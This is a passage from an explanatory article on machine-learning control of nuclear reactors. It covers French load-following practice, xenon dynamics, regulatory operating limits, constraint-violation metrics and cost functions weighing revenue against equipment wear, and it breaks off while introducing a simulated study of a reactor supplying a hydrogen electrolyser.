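# Machine-learning control of nuclear reactors: keeping to operating limits while serving economy and the grid

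## How a power reactor is controlled and why its output is varied

Machine-learning control of a nuclear reactor means letting a computer program make some of the decisions that set the reactor's power, where the program learns from data or simulated practice instead of following rules written by an engineer. It might decide how far to insert the control rods, when to change the chemistry of the cooling water, or which temperature the plant's existing controllers should aim for. Researchers have so far tried it mostly in simulation. They are interested in it because the way nuclear plants run is changing. Utilities have usually preferred to run them at full power, since fuel is a small part of the cost, but as wind and solar capacity grows, some utilities now have to turn their reactors down and up again, in places twice a day. Every such manoeuvre sets off processes in the core that last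 much longer than the manoeuvre.

Most power reactors are pressurised water reactors. In these, uranium fuel heats water that circulates in a closed primary circuit. The water is kept at about 155 times atmospheric pressure so that it stays liquid at around 300°C. It passes through steam generators, where it boils the water of a separate secondary circuit, and the steam drives a turbine and generator. Changing the plant's output therefore means changing the heat the core produces and the steam the turbine takes together.

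### What grid operators ask for

Production and consumption on an electricity grid must match at every moment, or the grid's frequency moves away from its nominal value, which is 50 Hz in Europe. Power plants help keep this balance in several ways. In load following, a plant changes its output to match planned or real-time changes in demand, usually over tens of minutes or hours. In frequency regulation, it makes small, continual, automatic corrections within seconds to minutes. To provide reserve, it runs below the power it could reach, so that the grid operator can call on the difference if another plant fails or demand jumps.

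France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors and has varied their output since the 1980s. EDF, the country's main utility, gives the operating figures in its *Etude sur la modulation* (2026). A French reactor can go from full power to 20% in about 30 minutes. The usual ramp is 30 MW per minute for the 900 MW series and 40 MW per minute for the larger ones, or roughly 3% of full power a minute. By contract, each unit must be able to make two deep reductions a day and return to full power in about half an hour. For frequency regulation, the reactor runs at around 92% of its rated power and varies its output by up to 80 MW either way. If 20% is still too much, the operators disconnect the unit, which must then stay off for at least 24 hours.

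The 20% floor is the lowest power at which all the plant's regulating systems can stay in automatic mode.

EDF defines modulation as any reduction below available power, including shutdowns, that is not caused by refuelling, maintenance, faults, or environmental and regulatory limits. According to EDF, modulation doubled from 15 TWh in 2019 to more than 30 TWh in 2024. It reached 33 TWh in 2025, equal to about 9% of the 373.0 TWh of nuclear generation reported for that year by RTE, the French transmission grid operator. The record is over 50 TWh, set in 1994, when France had more reactors than its consumption required. In 2000 the reductions came mostly at night, but by 2024 a second, higher peak had appeared between 11:00 and 17:00, when solar panels produce most. EDF expects modulation to reach 42.5 TWh in 2028.

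These figures show what reactors designed for flexibility can do, and should not be taken as typical of other fleets. The costs and earnings of flexible running are a separate matter from whether the core can do it, which depends on how its neutrons behave.

### Reactivity, delayed neutrons and feedback

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. Physicists write *k* for the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Power holds steady when *k* = 1. Reactivity, defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures the distance from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Reactivity is zero whenever power is steady, whether the reactor is running at half power or full power. To change power, a controller moves reactivity away from zero for a while and then brings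 it back.

Rods and operators can control a reactor because some of its neutrons are delayed. Most are prompt, meaning they appear at the instant of fission, and a generation of prompt neutrons in a water-cooled reactor lasts a tenth of a millisecond or less. If all neutrons were prompt, a *k* of 1.001 at 10,000 generations a second would increase power more than 20,000-fold in one second. But about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium-235 come from the decay of certain fission products, with delays from a fraction of a second to more than a minute. As long as the added reactivity stays well below that 0.65%, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, so the same *k* of 1.001 increases power by a factor of only about 2.7 each minute.

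Much of the remaining control comes from the effect of temperature on reactivity. As fuel heats up, its uranium-238 captures more neutrons without fission, and reactivity drops almost at once. A few seconds later, the water heats up and becomes less dense. It then slows fewer neutrons to the speeds at which they most readily split uranium-235, which in normal operation lowers reactivity further. Both effects oppose a change in power. They also let a pressurised water reactor partly follow its turbine without action by the control system. If the turbine draws less steam, the primary water returns to the core warmer, reactivity falls, and the core's power drops towards the new demand. However, the plant settles at a different temperature, which the control system has to correct.

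### Rods, boron and coolant flow

Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons. Electromagnetic drives move them up and down in small steps, at no more than a centimetre or two a second in a typical pressurised water reactor, and the effect on reactivity is immediate. French reactors have extra groups of rods for load changes. However, rods distort the distribution of power in the core because they enter from the top. Fuel next to an inserted rod also burns more slowly, so when the rod is withdrawn that fuel produces more power than its surroundings, which raises the risk of a hot spot. The drives wear with every step. On the most heavily used drives of the 1,300 MW series, EDF attributes only about 10% of the wear to manoeuvres other than frequency regulation, because a deep power reduction takes far fewer rod movements than frequency regulation does.

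Boron dissolved in the primary water absorbs neutrons evenly throughout the core. Operators add boric acid to lower reactivity and dilute with pure water to raise it. The change takes minutes to begin and can take hours to complete, so boron suits slow corrections. Dilution becomes harder as the fuel ages because little boron remains in the water, and removing a given amount means exchanging a larger volume. All the displaced water needs treatment before reuse or discharge, which can stop a reactor from manoeuvring even when the core is ready. The French fleet has lost as much as 56 reactor-weeks of manoeuvrability in a year to faults in the equipment that treats primary effluent.

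In a boiling water reactor, where the water boils in the core, operators can also control power by changing the coolant flow. Faster flow sweeps out steam bubbles, leaving denser water that slows more neutrons, and power rises within seconds. A pressurised water reactor normally keeps its primary pumps at constant speed and varies only the flow on the secondary side.

### A xenon transient, hour by hour

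Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons more strongly than any other known nuclide. Only about 5% of it comes directly from fission. The rest comes from iodine-135, which fission produces in proportion to power and which decays into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.6 hours. Xenon-135 is removed when it decays, with a half-life of about 9.1 hours, or when it captures a neutron and becomes xenon-136, which absorbs very few neutrons. So its production reflects the reactor's power over the past several hours, while its removal depends largely on the current power.

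Two equations describe this for a core treated as a single point. Let *P* be power as a fraction of full power, *I* the amount of iodine and *X* the amount of xenon, with time in hours:

d*I*/d*t* = 0.95*P* − 0.105*I*

d*X*/d*t* = 0.05*P* + 0.105*I* − 0.076*X* − 0.30*PX*

The coefficients 0.105 and 0.076 follow from the half-lives. The 0.30 is assumed. It makes neutron capture at full power four times as fast as decay, which is plausible for a power reactor, though the value differs between designs. Suppose the reactor has run at full power for several days and the operators then cut power to 50%. With both amounts set to 100 at the start, the equations give the following.

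| Hours after the cut | Iodine-135 | Xenon-135 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91 | 120 |
| 5 | 80 | 128 |
| 10 | 67 | 121 |
| 20 | 56 | 100 |
| 40 | 51 | 85 |

The cut in power immediately halves the removal of xenon by neutron capture, but iodine left from the hours at full power keeps decaying into xenon, so xenon accumulates. After about five hours, the stock of iodine has shrunk enough that xenon is removed as fast as it forms. Xenon then declines, passes its starting level after about 20 hours, and settles about 17% below it after two days.

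Throughout this time the power is supposed to stay at exactly 50%, so the operators first have to add reactivity, by diluting boron or withdrawing rods, to make up for the growing absorption. Then they have to remove reactivity for a day or more. In a core like this one, xenon at full power takes away about 2% in reactivity, so the rise in xenon to 128 takes away another 0.6%, which is close to the delayed-neutron fraction. Adding that much reactivity within a second would be dangerous, but over five hours the operators can do it through steady correction.

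In a real schedule, power rarely stays constant for two days. If the operators return to full power after eight hours, with xenon at 125, the restored neutron flux burns it down to about 109 within the first hour and to about 87 after six or seven hours. The operators then have to correct reactivity in the opposite direction, and quickly. With two reductions a day, each one starts before the xenon from the last has settled. This is why EDF has the crew prepare for each power change separately. Moving the hour of a planned return to full power changes the reactivity that the crew will find when they begin.

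The single-point equations leave out the shape of the core, which is several metres tall. What happens at the top can differ from what happens at the bottom, and the difference can feed itself. Say that rods enter from above and push power down into the lower half:

1. In the upper half there are fewer neutrons to burn off xenon, while iodine from earlier goes on supplying it. Absorption there rises and power falls further.
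2. In the lower half the stronger flux burns xenon away, so power there rises further. Fission there also produces more iodine.
3. After several hours the extra iodine in the lower half has decayed into extra xenon, and the upper half, short of new iodine, has begun to run out of it. Power moves back upwards.
4. The upper half now goes through what the lower half went through, and the cycle repeats over roughly a day.

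Strong temperature feedback damps this swing. Where damping is weak, the swing can persist or grow, and local power can change greatly while total power stays almost constant, so an operator who watched only the total would miss it. Pressurised water reactors therefore have separate neutron detectors for the upper and lower halves of the core. The plant uses their readings to compute the axial offset, which is the power made in the upper half minus the power made in the lower half, divided by total power. With 48% of the power made in the upper half and 52% in the lower, the axial offset is −4%.

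French crews use rods and boron to keep a closely related quantity, the axial power difference, near a reference value and inside a permitted region. This region is smaller for the older 900 MW reactors than for the 1,300 MW ones, and EDF reports that deep power reductions in close succession make it hard to keep the older reactors inside it. Sometimes the crew has to hold such a reactor at intermediate power before returning it to full power. Total power is easier to control than the axial offset, and a controller that tracked demand perfectly but ignored the offset would be of little use.

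### The layers of control

At the lowest layer, individual loops each hold one measured quantity at a target value, its setpoint. One loop moves rods to hold the average temperature of the primary water, another adjusts feedwater to hold the level in a steam generator, and others look after pressure and turbine speed. Many of them use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control or a part of it. With *e* for the error, the gap between setpoint and measurement, a PID controller computes its output as

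*u* = *A*·*e* + *B*·∫*e* d*t* + *C*·d*e*/d*t*

where engineers choose the constants *A*, *B* and *C* for each loop. The first term responds to the present error. The integral term grows for as long as an error persists and so removes lasting offsets. The derivative term responds to the speed of change and damps overshoot. PID control is cheap, and engineers have long experience in tuning and testing it. But each loop acts on its own error, and nothing in the formula represents the xenon of five hours from now.

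Supervisory control sets the setpoints for the control loops, including the one for primary temperature. The heat that crosses a steam generator is proportional to the gap between the average primary temperature and the steam temperature, so more power requires a wider gap. The designers of the French plants let the primary temperature rise a little with power and the steam temperature fall, which puts most of the strain on the secondary side rather than the primary circuit. The supervisor converts a new power target into a new temperature setpoint, and the rod loop moves the control rods until the primary temperature matches it. A supervisor can read setpoints from a fixed table, or it can compute a sequence of moves in advance, as model predictive control does.

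Much of the research on learned control concerns this layer or replaces a loop below it with a learned controller. The learned part is often a neural network, a mathematical function that combines its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps. Training automatically adjusts the weights in these sums, over many examples or trials, until the network's outputs score well on a chosen measure.

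Human operators supervise all of this and do much of the forward planning themselves. RTE can request a power change with as little as 20 minutes' notice. EDF considers that enough in most cases, but the shift manager decides and may postpone the change if the crew is not ready. At the Cattenom plant, EDF is testing a tool that simulates a power change in three dimensions before the crew carries it out. The tool only advises the operators, who make the decision.

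The protection system is separate from all these layers, with its own logic and usually its own sensors. It compares a small number of measurements with fixed protection setpoints. When enough of its channels show that a measurement has reached its setpoint, it cuts the current that holds up the rods, and they fall into the core in about two seconds. No command from the control system can prevent this.

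That separation is the main reason engineers can consider an unproven controller. If the controller runs the plant badly, the likely result is an unwanted shutdown and lost production. The controller still matters to safety, because the analyses showing that the protection system acts in time assume that a disturbance begins from a normal state, with power, temperature and axial offset inside their permitted ranges. The control system and the operators keep the plant in that state.

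## Operating limits, protection setpoints and safety limits

Every licensed reactor has a document listing the bounds it must stay within. US operators call it the technical specifications, and section 50.36 of the Code of Federal Regulations prescribes its contents. The numbers come from the plant's safety analysis, which predicts how the plant would behave in faults and accidents. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the technical specifications set the limit at that pressure. Three kinds of bound matter for control: operating limits, protection setpoints and safety limits.

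A safety limit is a bound on an important process variable, such as temperature or pressure, that protects a physical barrier that prevents the uncontrolled release of radioactivity. The main barriers are the cladding (the metal tube around the fuel) and the walls of the primary circuit. If the plant exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut the reactor down, report the cause, and wait for the NRC's permission to restart.

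A protection setpoint is the value at which automatic protective equipment acts. Under section 50.36, the operator must choose it so that this action corrects an abnormal situation before the plant reaches a safety limit.

Operating limits are among what the regulation calls limiting conditions for operation. It defines these as "the lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation", and many of them concern pumps, valves and instruments. The operator must also set one for any process variable or operating restriction that is a starting condition in the accident analyses, such as axial offset or local heat rate. In Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of US licensing rules, "operating limits" are bounds whose breach could make a required safety function fail.

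The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes nearly the same scheme under other names in *Operational Limits and Conditions and Operating Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* (2022).

| Bound | US term | IAEA term | What follows a breach in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limit | Limiting condition for operation | Limit for normal operation | The crew takes the remedial action in the specifications, or shuts down |
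| Protection setpoint | Limiting safety system setting | Safety system setting | The protection system acts, usually by shutting down the reactor |
| Safety limit | Safety limit | Safety limit | The operator shuts down and needs the NRC's permission to restart |

The IAEA uses cladding temperature to illustrate how the limits nest. Plants do not normally measure this temperature, so the safety analysis relates it to the coolant temperature, which they do measure. As the coolant temperature rises above its normal range, it reaches an alarm setting, then the operating limit, then the protection setpoint, and finally the value that corresponds to the cladding safety limit. A load change may raise it to the alarm setting. If it passes the operating limit, the crew can still bring it back without a shutdown. At the setpoint the protection system acts, but the temperature keeps rising briefly because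 the equipment takes time to respond, so the gap between the setpoint and the safety limit has to cover that rise. The IAEA does not exclude local fuel damage even when the safety limit is not exceeded, so a controller that regularly relied on the protection system would be a poor one.

Designers set the operating limits as constraints on a learned controller. They have little reason to add protection setpoints and safety limits as separate constraints, since a plant within its operating limits should already be clear of both. They sometimes add tighter bounds of their own to reduce wear, such as a cap on rod steps per hour. These bounds have no legal force, and the utility may trade them against revenue. When researchers write that a controller satisfied all constraints, they may mean the operating limits or these added bounds, and the claim carries much more weight if the numbers come from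 a plant's technical specifications.

### The limits that bind during load following

Local heat rate is the power produced by a short length of fuel rod. If it is too high, the fuel can melt at its centre. It also determines how hot the cladding would get if the reactor lost its coolant. For that accident, the NRC (2001) gives a cladding limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) in a since-revised commentary on the specifications. The specifications express the limit on local heat rate as a peaking factor, *F*<sub>Q</sub>, which is the highest heat rate anywhere in the core divided by the average. At full power the limit is typically about 2.32, and lower near the top of the core. At a fraction *P* of full power, down to one half, the limit is 2.32/*P*, which gives 2.9 at 80% power. The average heat rate falls in proportion to power, so the highest heat rate allowed stays the same.

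No instrument displays *F*<sub>Q</sub> continuously. The crew maps the core's power about once a month with detectors inside the core, usually with the reactor close to equilibrium, and multiplies the measured *F*<sub>Q</sub> by 1.0815 to allow for manufacturing tolerances and measurement error. A map made at steady power does not show the distortions that load following causes, so in one of the NRC's standard methods engineers multiply again by a factor calculated from the worst manoeuvres they expect. If the map gives 2.00, the allowance for tolerances and error raises it to 2.16, which is within the limit of 2.32. A manoeuvre factor of 1.10 then raises it to 2.38, which exceeds the limit. The core complies while its power is steady but might not during the next load change, so the operator has four hours to narrow the permitted range of axial power difference.

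A controller therefore cannot monitor *F*<sub>Q</sub> from minute to minute. It can, however, keep the axial power difference and the rod positions, which the plant measures continuously, inside ranges for which engineers have calculated that *F*<sub>Q</sub> will stay within its limit. Westinghouse (2013), the reactor supplier, calls a combination of an axial band and rod insertion limits an operating space. It proposed letting a plant whose *F*<sub>Q</sub> is too high move to a more restrictive operating space instead of reducing power.

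Another limit is meant to prevent the boiling crisis, in which heat leaves the cladding so fast that steam bubbles merge into a film, insulating the metal and making its temperature jump. Engineers use the coolant's pressure, temperature and flow to calculate the margin, which is the heat flux that would cause the crisis divided by the actual heat flux. The plant must operate with enough margin that, if the coolant pumps failed, the hottest rod would have at least a 95% probability of avoiding the crisis, at 95% confidence. One of the operating limits that maintain this margin caps the total power of the hottest rod relative to the average rod, and the crew checks it with the same core maps.

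Limits on axial offset keep power from concentrating at one end of the core, where it would raise the local heat rate. They also restrain xenon swings between the top and bottom halves. Detectors outside the core measure the offset continuously, so its limits are among the easiest core limits to give to a controller.

Rod insertion has a limit because a rod that is already in the core has little absorption left to add when the protection system drops it. The rods must be able to shut the reactor down even if the most effective one sticks in its withdrawn position. The limit also reduces the energy released if a mechanical failure throws a rod out of the core, since a deeply inserted rod adds more reactivity as it leaves. Sensors measure the rod positions, but the limit is calculated and usually allows deeper insertion at lower power.

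Contact between the fuel and its cladding limits how fast a reactor can change power. When power rises, the fuel pellets expand more than the cladding around them and press on it. This stress, together with corrosive fission products such as iodine, can crack the cladding. During a long period at low power, the gap between the cladding and the cooler, smaller pellets closes, so a fast return to high power strains the cladding more. Fuel suppliers then restrict the rate of increase, often to a few per cent of full power an hour. Plant instruments measure power and its rate of change, but the stress in the cladding has to be calculated from the fuel's history.

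Coolant temperature has an upper and a lower limit, and the IAEA also recommends limits on how fast it may change. Hotter coolant reduces the margin to the boiling crisis, and rapid temperature changes stress thick metal parts such as the reactor vessel. Thermometers in the primary circuit measure the coolant temperature directly.

### An axial-offset calculation

With a reference offset of zero and a permitted band of 5% on either side, a core producing 52% of its power in the upper half and 48% in the lower has an offset of (52 − 48)/100 = 4%, which is inside the band. If another 1% of the core's power moves to the upper half, the split becomes 53 and 47 and the offset rises to 6%, which is a breach. Each 1% of power that moves from one half to the other changes the offset by two percentage points, so the band allows a shift of only 2.5% of the core's power from an even split.

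The reference is often not zero. In an example from *Axial Flux Difference*, an educational web page, the reference is −5% and the core may operate between −10% and 0%. A 52–48 split in favour of the upper half, an offset of +4%, is then a breach, while a 53–47 split in favour of the lower half, an offset of −6%, is allowed. With the same ±5% band around a zero reference, the first would be allowed and the second would be a breach.

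The US specifications also use a slightly different quantity, the axial flux difference, which is the gap between the halves as a share of full power. At full power it equals the axial offset, but at half power an offset of 6% is a flux difference of 3%. Applying a 5% band meant for flux difference to the axial offset therefore makes the test twice as strict at half power.

### Limits that depend on time and history

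The standard document for plants designed by Westinghouse, the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), contains a version of the axial limit that cannot be reduced to a fixed line. What counts as a breach depends on power and on the previous 24 hours:

- At 90% of full power or more, the crew has 15 minutes to bring the flux difference back into the band. If it fails, it has another 15 minutes to reduce power below 90%.
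- Between 50% and 90%, the plant may be outside the band for a total of one hour in any 24, as long as it stays inside a wider set of outer limits. Beyond either allowance, the crew must go below 50% power within 30 minutes.
- Below 50%, the plant may leave the band freely, but above 15% power each minute outside uses up half a minute of the hour.

Suppose a reactor at 80% power spends 40 minutes outside the band in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. The total of 70 minutes exceeds the one-hour allowance, so the crew must reduce power. If the reactor had been at 40% power in the morning, those 40 minutes would have counted as 20, the total would have been 50, and the afternoon's excursion would have been allowed. Brief and long small excursions therefore differ legally as well as physically, and a large excursion past the outer limits has no allowance. A controller that receives only the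 current offset and power cannot calculate how much of the hour remains, so it also needs a running total as an input.

Fuel history poses the same problem over a longer period. Two reactors can show identical readings at 60% power when one has been there for an hour and the other for several weeks. The first may be able to return to full power at its normal ramp rate, while the second may have to raise power over many hours. Either the controller must receive a calculated measure of the fuel's condition, or someone else must calculate the permitted rate and give it to the controller.

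Limits also change as the fuel ages and when the operator replaces it. In the version of the specifications with the one-hour allowance, the NRC has plants update the target flux difference after every 31 days' worth of full-power operation, unless they have their own approved schedule. Many other values apply to a single fuel cycle. Dominion Energy South Carolina's *License Amendment Request* for its Virgil C. Summer reactor proposes moving some of these limits from the technical specifications to a separate report on core operating limits. It also proposes a new method for *F*<sub>Q</sub>, because Westinghouse found the existing treatment was not cautious enough. A learned controller with last year's limits fixed in its weights would need retraining after such a change, but one that takes the current limits as inputs might not, provided its training covered the new values.

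Some grid requests are impossible to meet within the limits. If the fuel's condition restricts the climb to 3% of full power an hour, going from 50% to 100% takes almost 17 hours, so no controller can do it in 30 minutes without breaking the limit. The controller should keep to the limit and miss the target. A test that scores only how closely output follows demand would reward a controller for breaking the limit, so researchers should compare each controller with the best schedule the limits allow. Impossible requests are still useful in a test because they show whether the controller misses the target or breaks the limit.

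### Three measures of constraint violation

Researchers measure breaches in different ways. The share of time in breach is the fraction of time steps, across all runs, at which a variable is beyond its limit. The size of a breach is how far the variable goes beyond the limit, given as a maximum or an average. The share of runs with any breach counts a run as a failure even if the breach lasts only one time step. The feasibility rate is 100% minus this share.

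These measures can put the same controllers in different orders. Imagine three controllers, each tested in 100 simulated runs of 24 hours, with a limit on the axial power difference:

- Controller A breaks the limit in 40 runs, for 2 minutes each time, by 0.5 percentage points.
- Controller B breaks it in 2 runs, for 5 hours each time, by 1 point.
- Controller C breaks it in 5 runs, for 6 minutes each time, by 4 points.

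| Controller | Share of time in breach | Size of breach | Runs with any breach | Feasibility rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06% | 0.5 points | 40% | 60% |
| B | 0.42% | 1 point | 2% | 98% |
| C | 0.02% | 4 points | 5% | 95% |

C is best by time, A by size and B by the share of runs. Multiplying size by duration gives another order, with A first, C second and B last.

The better measure depends on the limit. If these runs took place at 80% power under the NRC's one-hour allowance, A would never use more than 2 minutes of it. C would also comply, as long as its 4 points stayed inside the outer limits. B would exceed the hour in both of its bad runs and force a power reduction, despite having the highest feasibility rate. For the outer limits, which have no allowance, the feasibility rate is a better guide because a single excursion forces a power reduction.

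The feasibility rate also depends on the length of the runs. A controller with a 1% chance of a breach on any day has a feasibility rate of 99% in one-day runs but about 74% in 30-day runs, if the days are independent. Feasibility rates from different studies are comparable only if the runs have similar lengths and similarly demanding power changes.

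## Economy and grid services as goals for the controller

A reactor can usually meet a request from the grid in several ways without breaking an operating limit. It can follow the request closely with many rod movements, or less closely with fewer. The crew can change the boron concentration, which produces more waste water, or move rods, which disturbs the axial offset. For a controller to choose between these options, engineers have to give it a cost function, a formula that adds up what a planned sequence of actions would cost and subtracts what it would earn.

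### The terms of a cost function

For one day of operation, a cost function in euros might look like this:

*J* = Σ ( −*pE* − *rR* + *a*|*E* − *D*| + *bN* + *cV* + *dH*² + *wW* + *fE* ) + *gU*

The sum runs over the intervals of the day, such as quarter-hours, and the controller searches for the actions that minimize *J*. Capital letters are quantities, and lowercase letters are their prices or weights.

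**Energy, *pE*.** *E* is the energy delivered and *p* is its market price. In France, an auction sets the spot price for each interval of the next day, so producers know these prices in advance. In the first half of 2026, they averaged €61.9 per MWh, according to RTE's *Bilan du système électrique premier semestre 2026* (2026), but they were negative for 407 hours, about a tenth of the time. When *p* is negative, *pE* is a cost to the producer.

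**Reserve, *rR*.** *R* is the capacity the plant holds back for the grid operator, and *r* is the payment for it. A 1,000 MW reactor running at 92% to provide frequency regulation gives up 80 MW of sales, which are worth about €5,000 an hour at the average price above and nothing when the price is zero.

The **tracking error**, *a*|*E* − *D*|, depends on *D*, the energy the plant has promised. French producers can revise their schedules until one hour before delivery. After that, RTE makes any adjustments, and producers pay for deviations.

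**Rod steps and valve travel (*bN* and *cV*)** represent wear on the rod drives and on the valves that regulate steam and feedwater. Frequency regulation causes most of the rod movement in French reactors, so selling more reserve usually increases both terms.

The thermal cycling term is *dH*², where *H* is the temperature change of a thick metal part during the interval. Because *H* is squared, one change of 10 degrees counts five times as much as five changes of 2 degrees combined.

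The waste-water term is *wW*, where *W* is the volume of primary water displaced by changes in boron and *w* is its weight. EDF attributes about 20% of its plants' radioactive liquid effluent to manoeuvring. The weight should depend on river flow, because plants are not allowed to discharge this effluent when the flow is too low or too high. The fleet lost 17 reactor-weeks of manoeuvrability to this restriction in 2022, but none in 2024 because river flows were high enough.

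**Fuel, *fE* and *gU*.** The core holds a fixed stock of fuel until the next refuelling. If the stock cannot sustain full power until then, each MWh produced today is one that the plant cannot sell later, so *f* should be the price that MWh would fetch later. EDF calculates such a "use value" and saves fuel when prices are low. Of the nearly 31 TWh of modulation in 2024, EDF had planned 18 TWh to save fuel, and 13 TWh came purely from a lack of profitable buyers. If the stock is too large, some fuel, *U*, is left unused at refuelling. Safety rules require the reactor to consume a minimum amount of fuel before refuelling, and in 2024 EDF had to postpone the refuelling of Saint-Alban 1 by a day to reach it.

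A controller that plans one day ahead cannot work out *f* or *g*, because both depend on prices and demand months away. Some forms of wear pose the same problem. Plant designers allow for a finite number of large temperature and pressure changes over a plant's life, and the operator counts them. EDF projects that some reactors would approach their allowance before their sixth ten-yearly inspection if modulation exceeded 80 TWh a year, far above today's level. The safety rules also limit extended operation at reduced power with rods inserted. In 2024, for the first time, several reactors had to restrict their load changes after repeated reductions. Over a single day, one more reduction seems to do almost no harm, so someone has to set a penalty for using up these allowances.

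### Weights, rankings and bounds

Unlike the operating limits, these goals may be traded against each other. In a weighted sum such as *J*, the weights set the trade-off. The table compares four invented schedules for the same day on two goals, small tracking error and few rod steps. Each MW of average error costs €100, and the last three columns give the total cost at three prices for a rod step.

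| Schedule | Average error | Rod steps | Cost at €1 a step | Cost at €4 a step | Cost at €16 a step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 MW | 400 | €800 | €2,000 | €6,800 |
| B | 8 MW | 200 | €1,000 | €1,600 | €4,000 |
| C | 14 MW | 150 | €1,550 | €2,000 | €3,800 |
| D | 16 MW | 100 | €1,700 | €2,000 | €3,200 |

None of the four is better than another on both goals, so all of them lie on the trade-off curve. The controller picks A if a step costs less than €2, B between €2 and €8, and D above €8. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling the price of both error and steps doesn't change the choice. But if a programmer switches the error from megawatts to kilowatts without adjusting its weight, tracking becomes a thousand times more important.

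No weighting of error against steps makes the controller pick C. Moving from B to C adds 6 MW of error to save 50 steps, while moving from C to D adds only 2 MW to save another 50, so either B or D always has a lower weighted sum than C. A weighted sum misses such points wherever the trade-off curve bulges towards more error and more steps, even if the plant's engineers would have liked the compromise.

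With a strict ranking, engineers don't have to decide how much of one goal to trade for another. The controller first finds the best value of the most important goal, then uses the next goal only to choose among the schedules that achieve it. With tracking ranked first, it picks schedule A, and would still do so if allowing another 0.1 MW of error could save 300 steps. Engineers can soften this by allowing a small loss on the first goal. A ranking works better when one goal is a contractual duty, such as providing reserve the plant has already sold, than when the goals are to limit two kinds of wear.

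The third method optimises one goal and puts bounds on the others. With a bound of 150 rod steps a day, the controller minimises the error and picks C, which the weighted sum could not reach. Maintenance engineers may find it easier to set a daily limit on steps than a penalty per step. But the controller is not penalised for using all 150 steps, and it cannot take another unless the engineers allow it to exceed the bound with a penalty.

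The numbers needed to set the controller's weights are spread across a utility's departments. Traders know the prices of energy and reserve, and fuel planners can calculate the fuel's use value. Component engineers can estimate the cost of a rod step by dividing the cost of replacing a drive by the number of steps it lasts. Chemists know how full the waste-water tanks are. Management would have to decide the rest, such as how much revenue to give up to spare a turbine that is due for replacement anyway. When researchers adjust the weights until a simulation looks reasonable, they make these business decisions themselves.

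The weights also need to be revised regularly, because the value of fuel changes through the cycle and the cost of waste water changes with the season. An optimiser that computes a new plan every few minutes can use new weights each time. A policy, a trained function that turns measurements directly into actions, reflects the weights used in its training. Its developers must either retrain it when the weights change or include the weights among its inputs from the start.

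### What flexible operation earns and costs

Jenkins, Zhou and colleagues (2018) made an early and influential estimate of the benefit of flexible operation in *The Benefits of Nuclear Flexibility in Power System Operations with Renewable Energy*. They added the physical restrictions on reactors, including those caused by xenon, to a model that schedules a whole grid's power plants using conventional optimisation, with no learned controller. Compared with reactors held at constant output, flexible reactors lowered the simulated system's operating cost, reduced the waste of wind and solar power, and increased their owners' revenue.

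Daily price swings have grown since then. RTE puts the average gap between the highest and lowest French price of the day at €111.3 per MWh in the first half of 2026, more than three times the average for 2010–2020. Yet RTE's *Bilan du premier semestre 2026 et perspectives sur la sécurité d’approvisionnement* (2026) reports that nuclear modulation at times of low prices fell to about 10 TWh, from 15–20 TWh a year earlier, even though prices were negative for 44 more hours. Wind and solar operators cut output by only 0.6 TWh more, too little to explain the fall. A more likely reason is that net exports rose by 13 TWh. EDF had forecast 35.6 TWh of modulation from all causes for 2026. A controller whose value depends on frequent deep reductions in output could therefore earn much less in one year than in another.

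On the cost side, EDF's February 2026 study gives estimates for the whole fleet, which it describes as a first exercise.

| Item | Extra cost per year |
|---|---|
| Full inspection of turbine steam valves every 6 years instead of 10 | €30 million |
| One additional steam-generator cleaning | €15–20 million |
| Chemicals for the primary circuit | up to €15 million |
| One additional employee per reactor | about €5 million |
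| Parts for feedwater pumps | about €3 million |
| Generator maintenance | €1.5–3.75 million |
| A 10% increase in all routine maintenance | €280 million |

The first six items total less than €80 million. The last is an assumption, and it is larger than all the others combined. EDF has found no clear link between modulation and the fouling that requires steam-generator cleaning, although several reactors fouled unexpectedly fast in 2025 after two years of heavy modulation. It also found no link between modulation and the stress corrosion cracking discovered in some of its reactors' pipes in 2022. The evidence for wear from modulation is therefore strong for some components and weak for others, and *b*, *c* and *d* in the cost function are very uncertain.

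That uncertainty can change the decision to reduce power. Spread over the 33 TWh of modulation in 2025, €280 million comes to about €8.50 for each MWh not produced. On working days in the first half of 2026, the average negative price was −€3.40 per MWh. At that price, reducing power avoids a loss of €3.40 per MWh and saves some fuel, so it pays only if the fuel is worth more than €5.10 per MWh. On weekends and public holidays, the average was −€29.30, so reducing power pays even if the fuel is worth nothing. If wear actually costs a quarter of the assumed figure, reducing power pays on working days too.

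Cost per MWh is a crude measure because wear depends on how the plant withholds the energy. EDF points out that one stop of ten days, ten stops of one day and twenty days at half power all withhold the same amount but strain the equipment differently. Stops and restarts are harder on the turbine than load changes. For the feedwater pumps, long operation at low power is worse than a complete stop. Reactors can also return late from a stop. Of the 74 stops that EDF made in 2024 to balance supply and demand, three ended about a day late and four about six hours late, when demand was rising and the reactors were needed.

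There is no published figure for the net result. Van Evert (2026), writing for the anti-nuclear group WISE, criticises EDF for not saying how much money it loses through modulation. Le Figaro (2026) cites an estimate of €4 billion a year, but this covers the whole French power system in a scenario of flat demand and growing wind and solar output. The estimate includes the effects of surplus electricity as well as wear, and part of it falls on renewables. A reactor controller could save at most a fraction of that sum, because better control of a plant does not create buyers for its electricity.

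### A controller that sells electricity and hydrogen

Hydrogen production can provide demand for a nuclear plant's output when electricity is cheap. *Grid-aware Online and Realtime Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Control and Optimization* (Olowu, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 1,000 MW nuclear plant that supplies heat and electricity to a 500 MW electrolyser, which splits steam into hydrogen and oxygen. The small test grid also includes a second electrolyser of 200 MW, a 100 MW solar plant and a 50 MWh battery.

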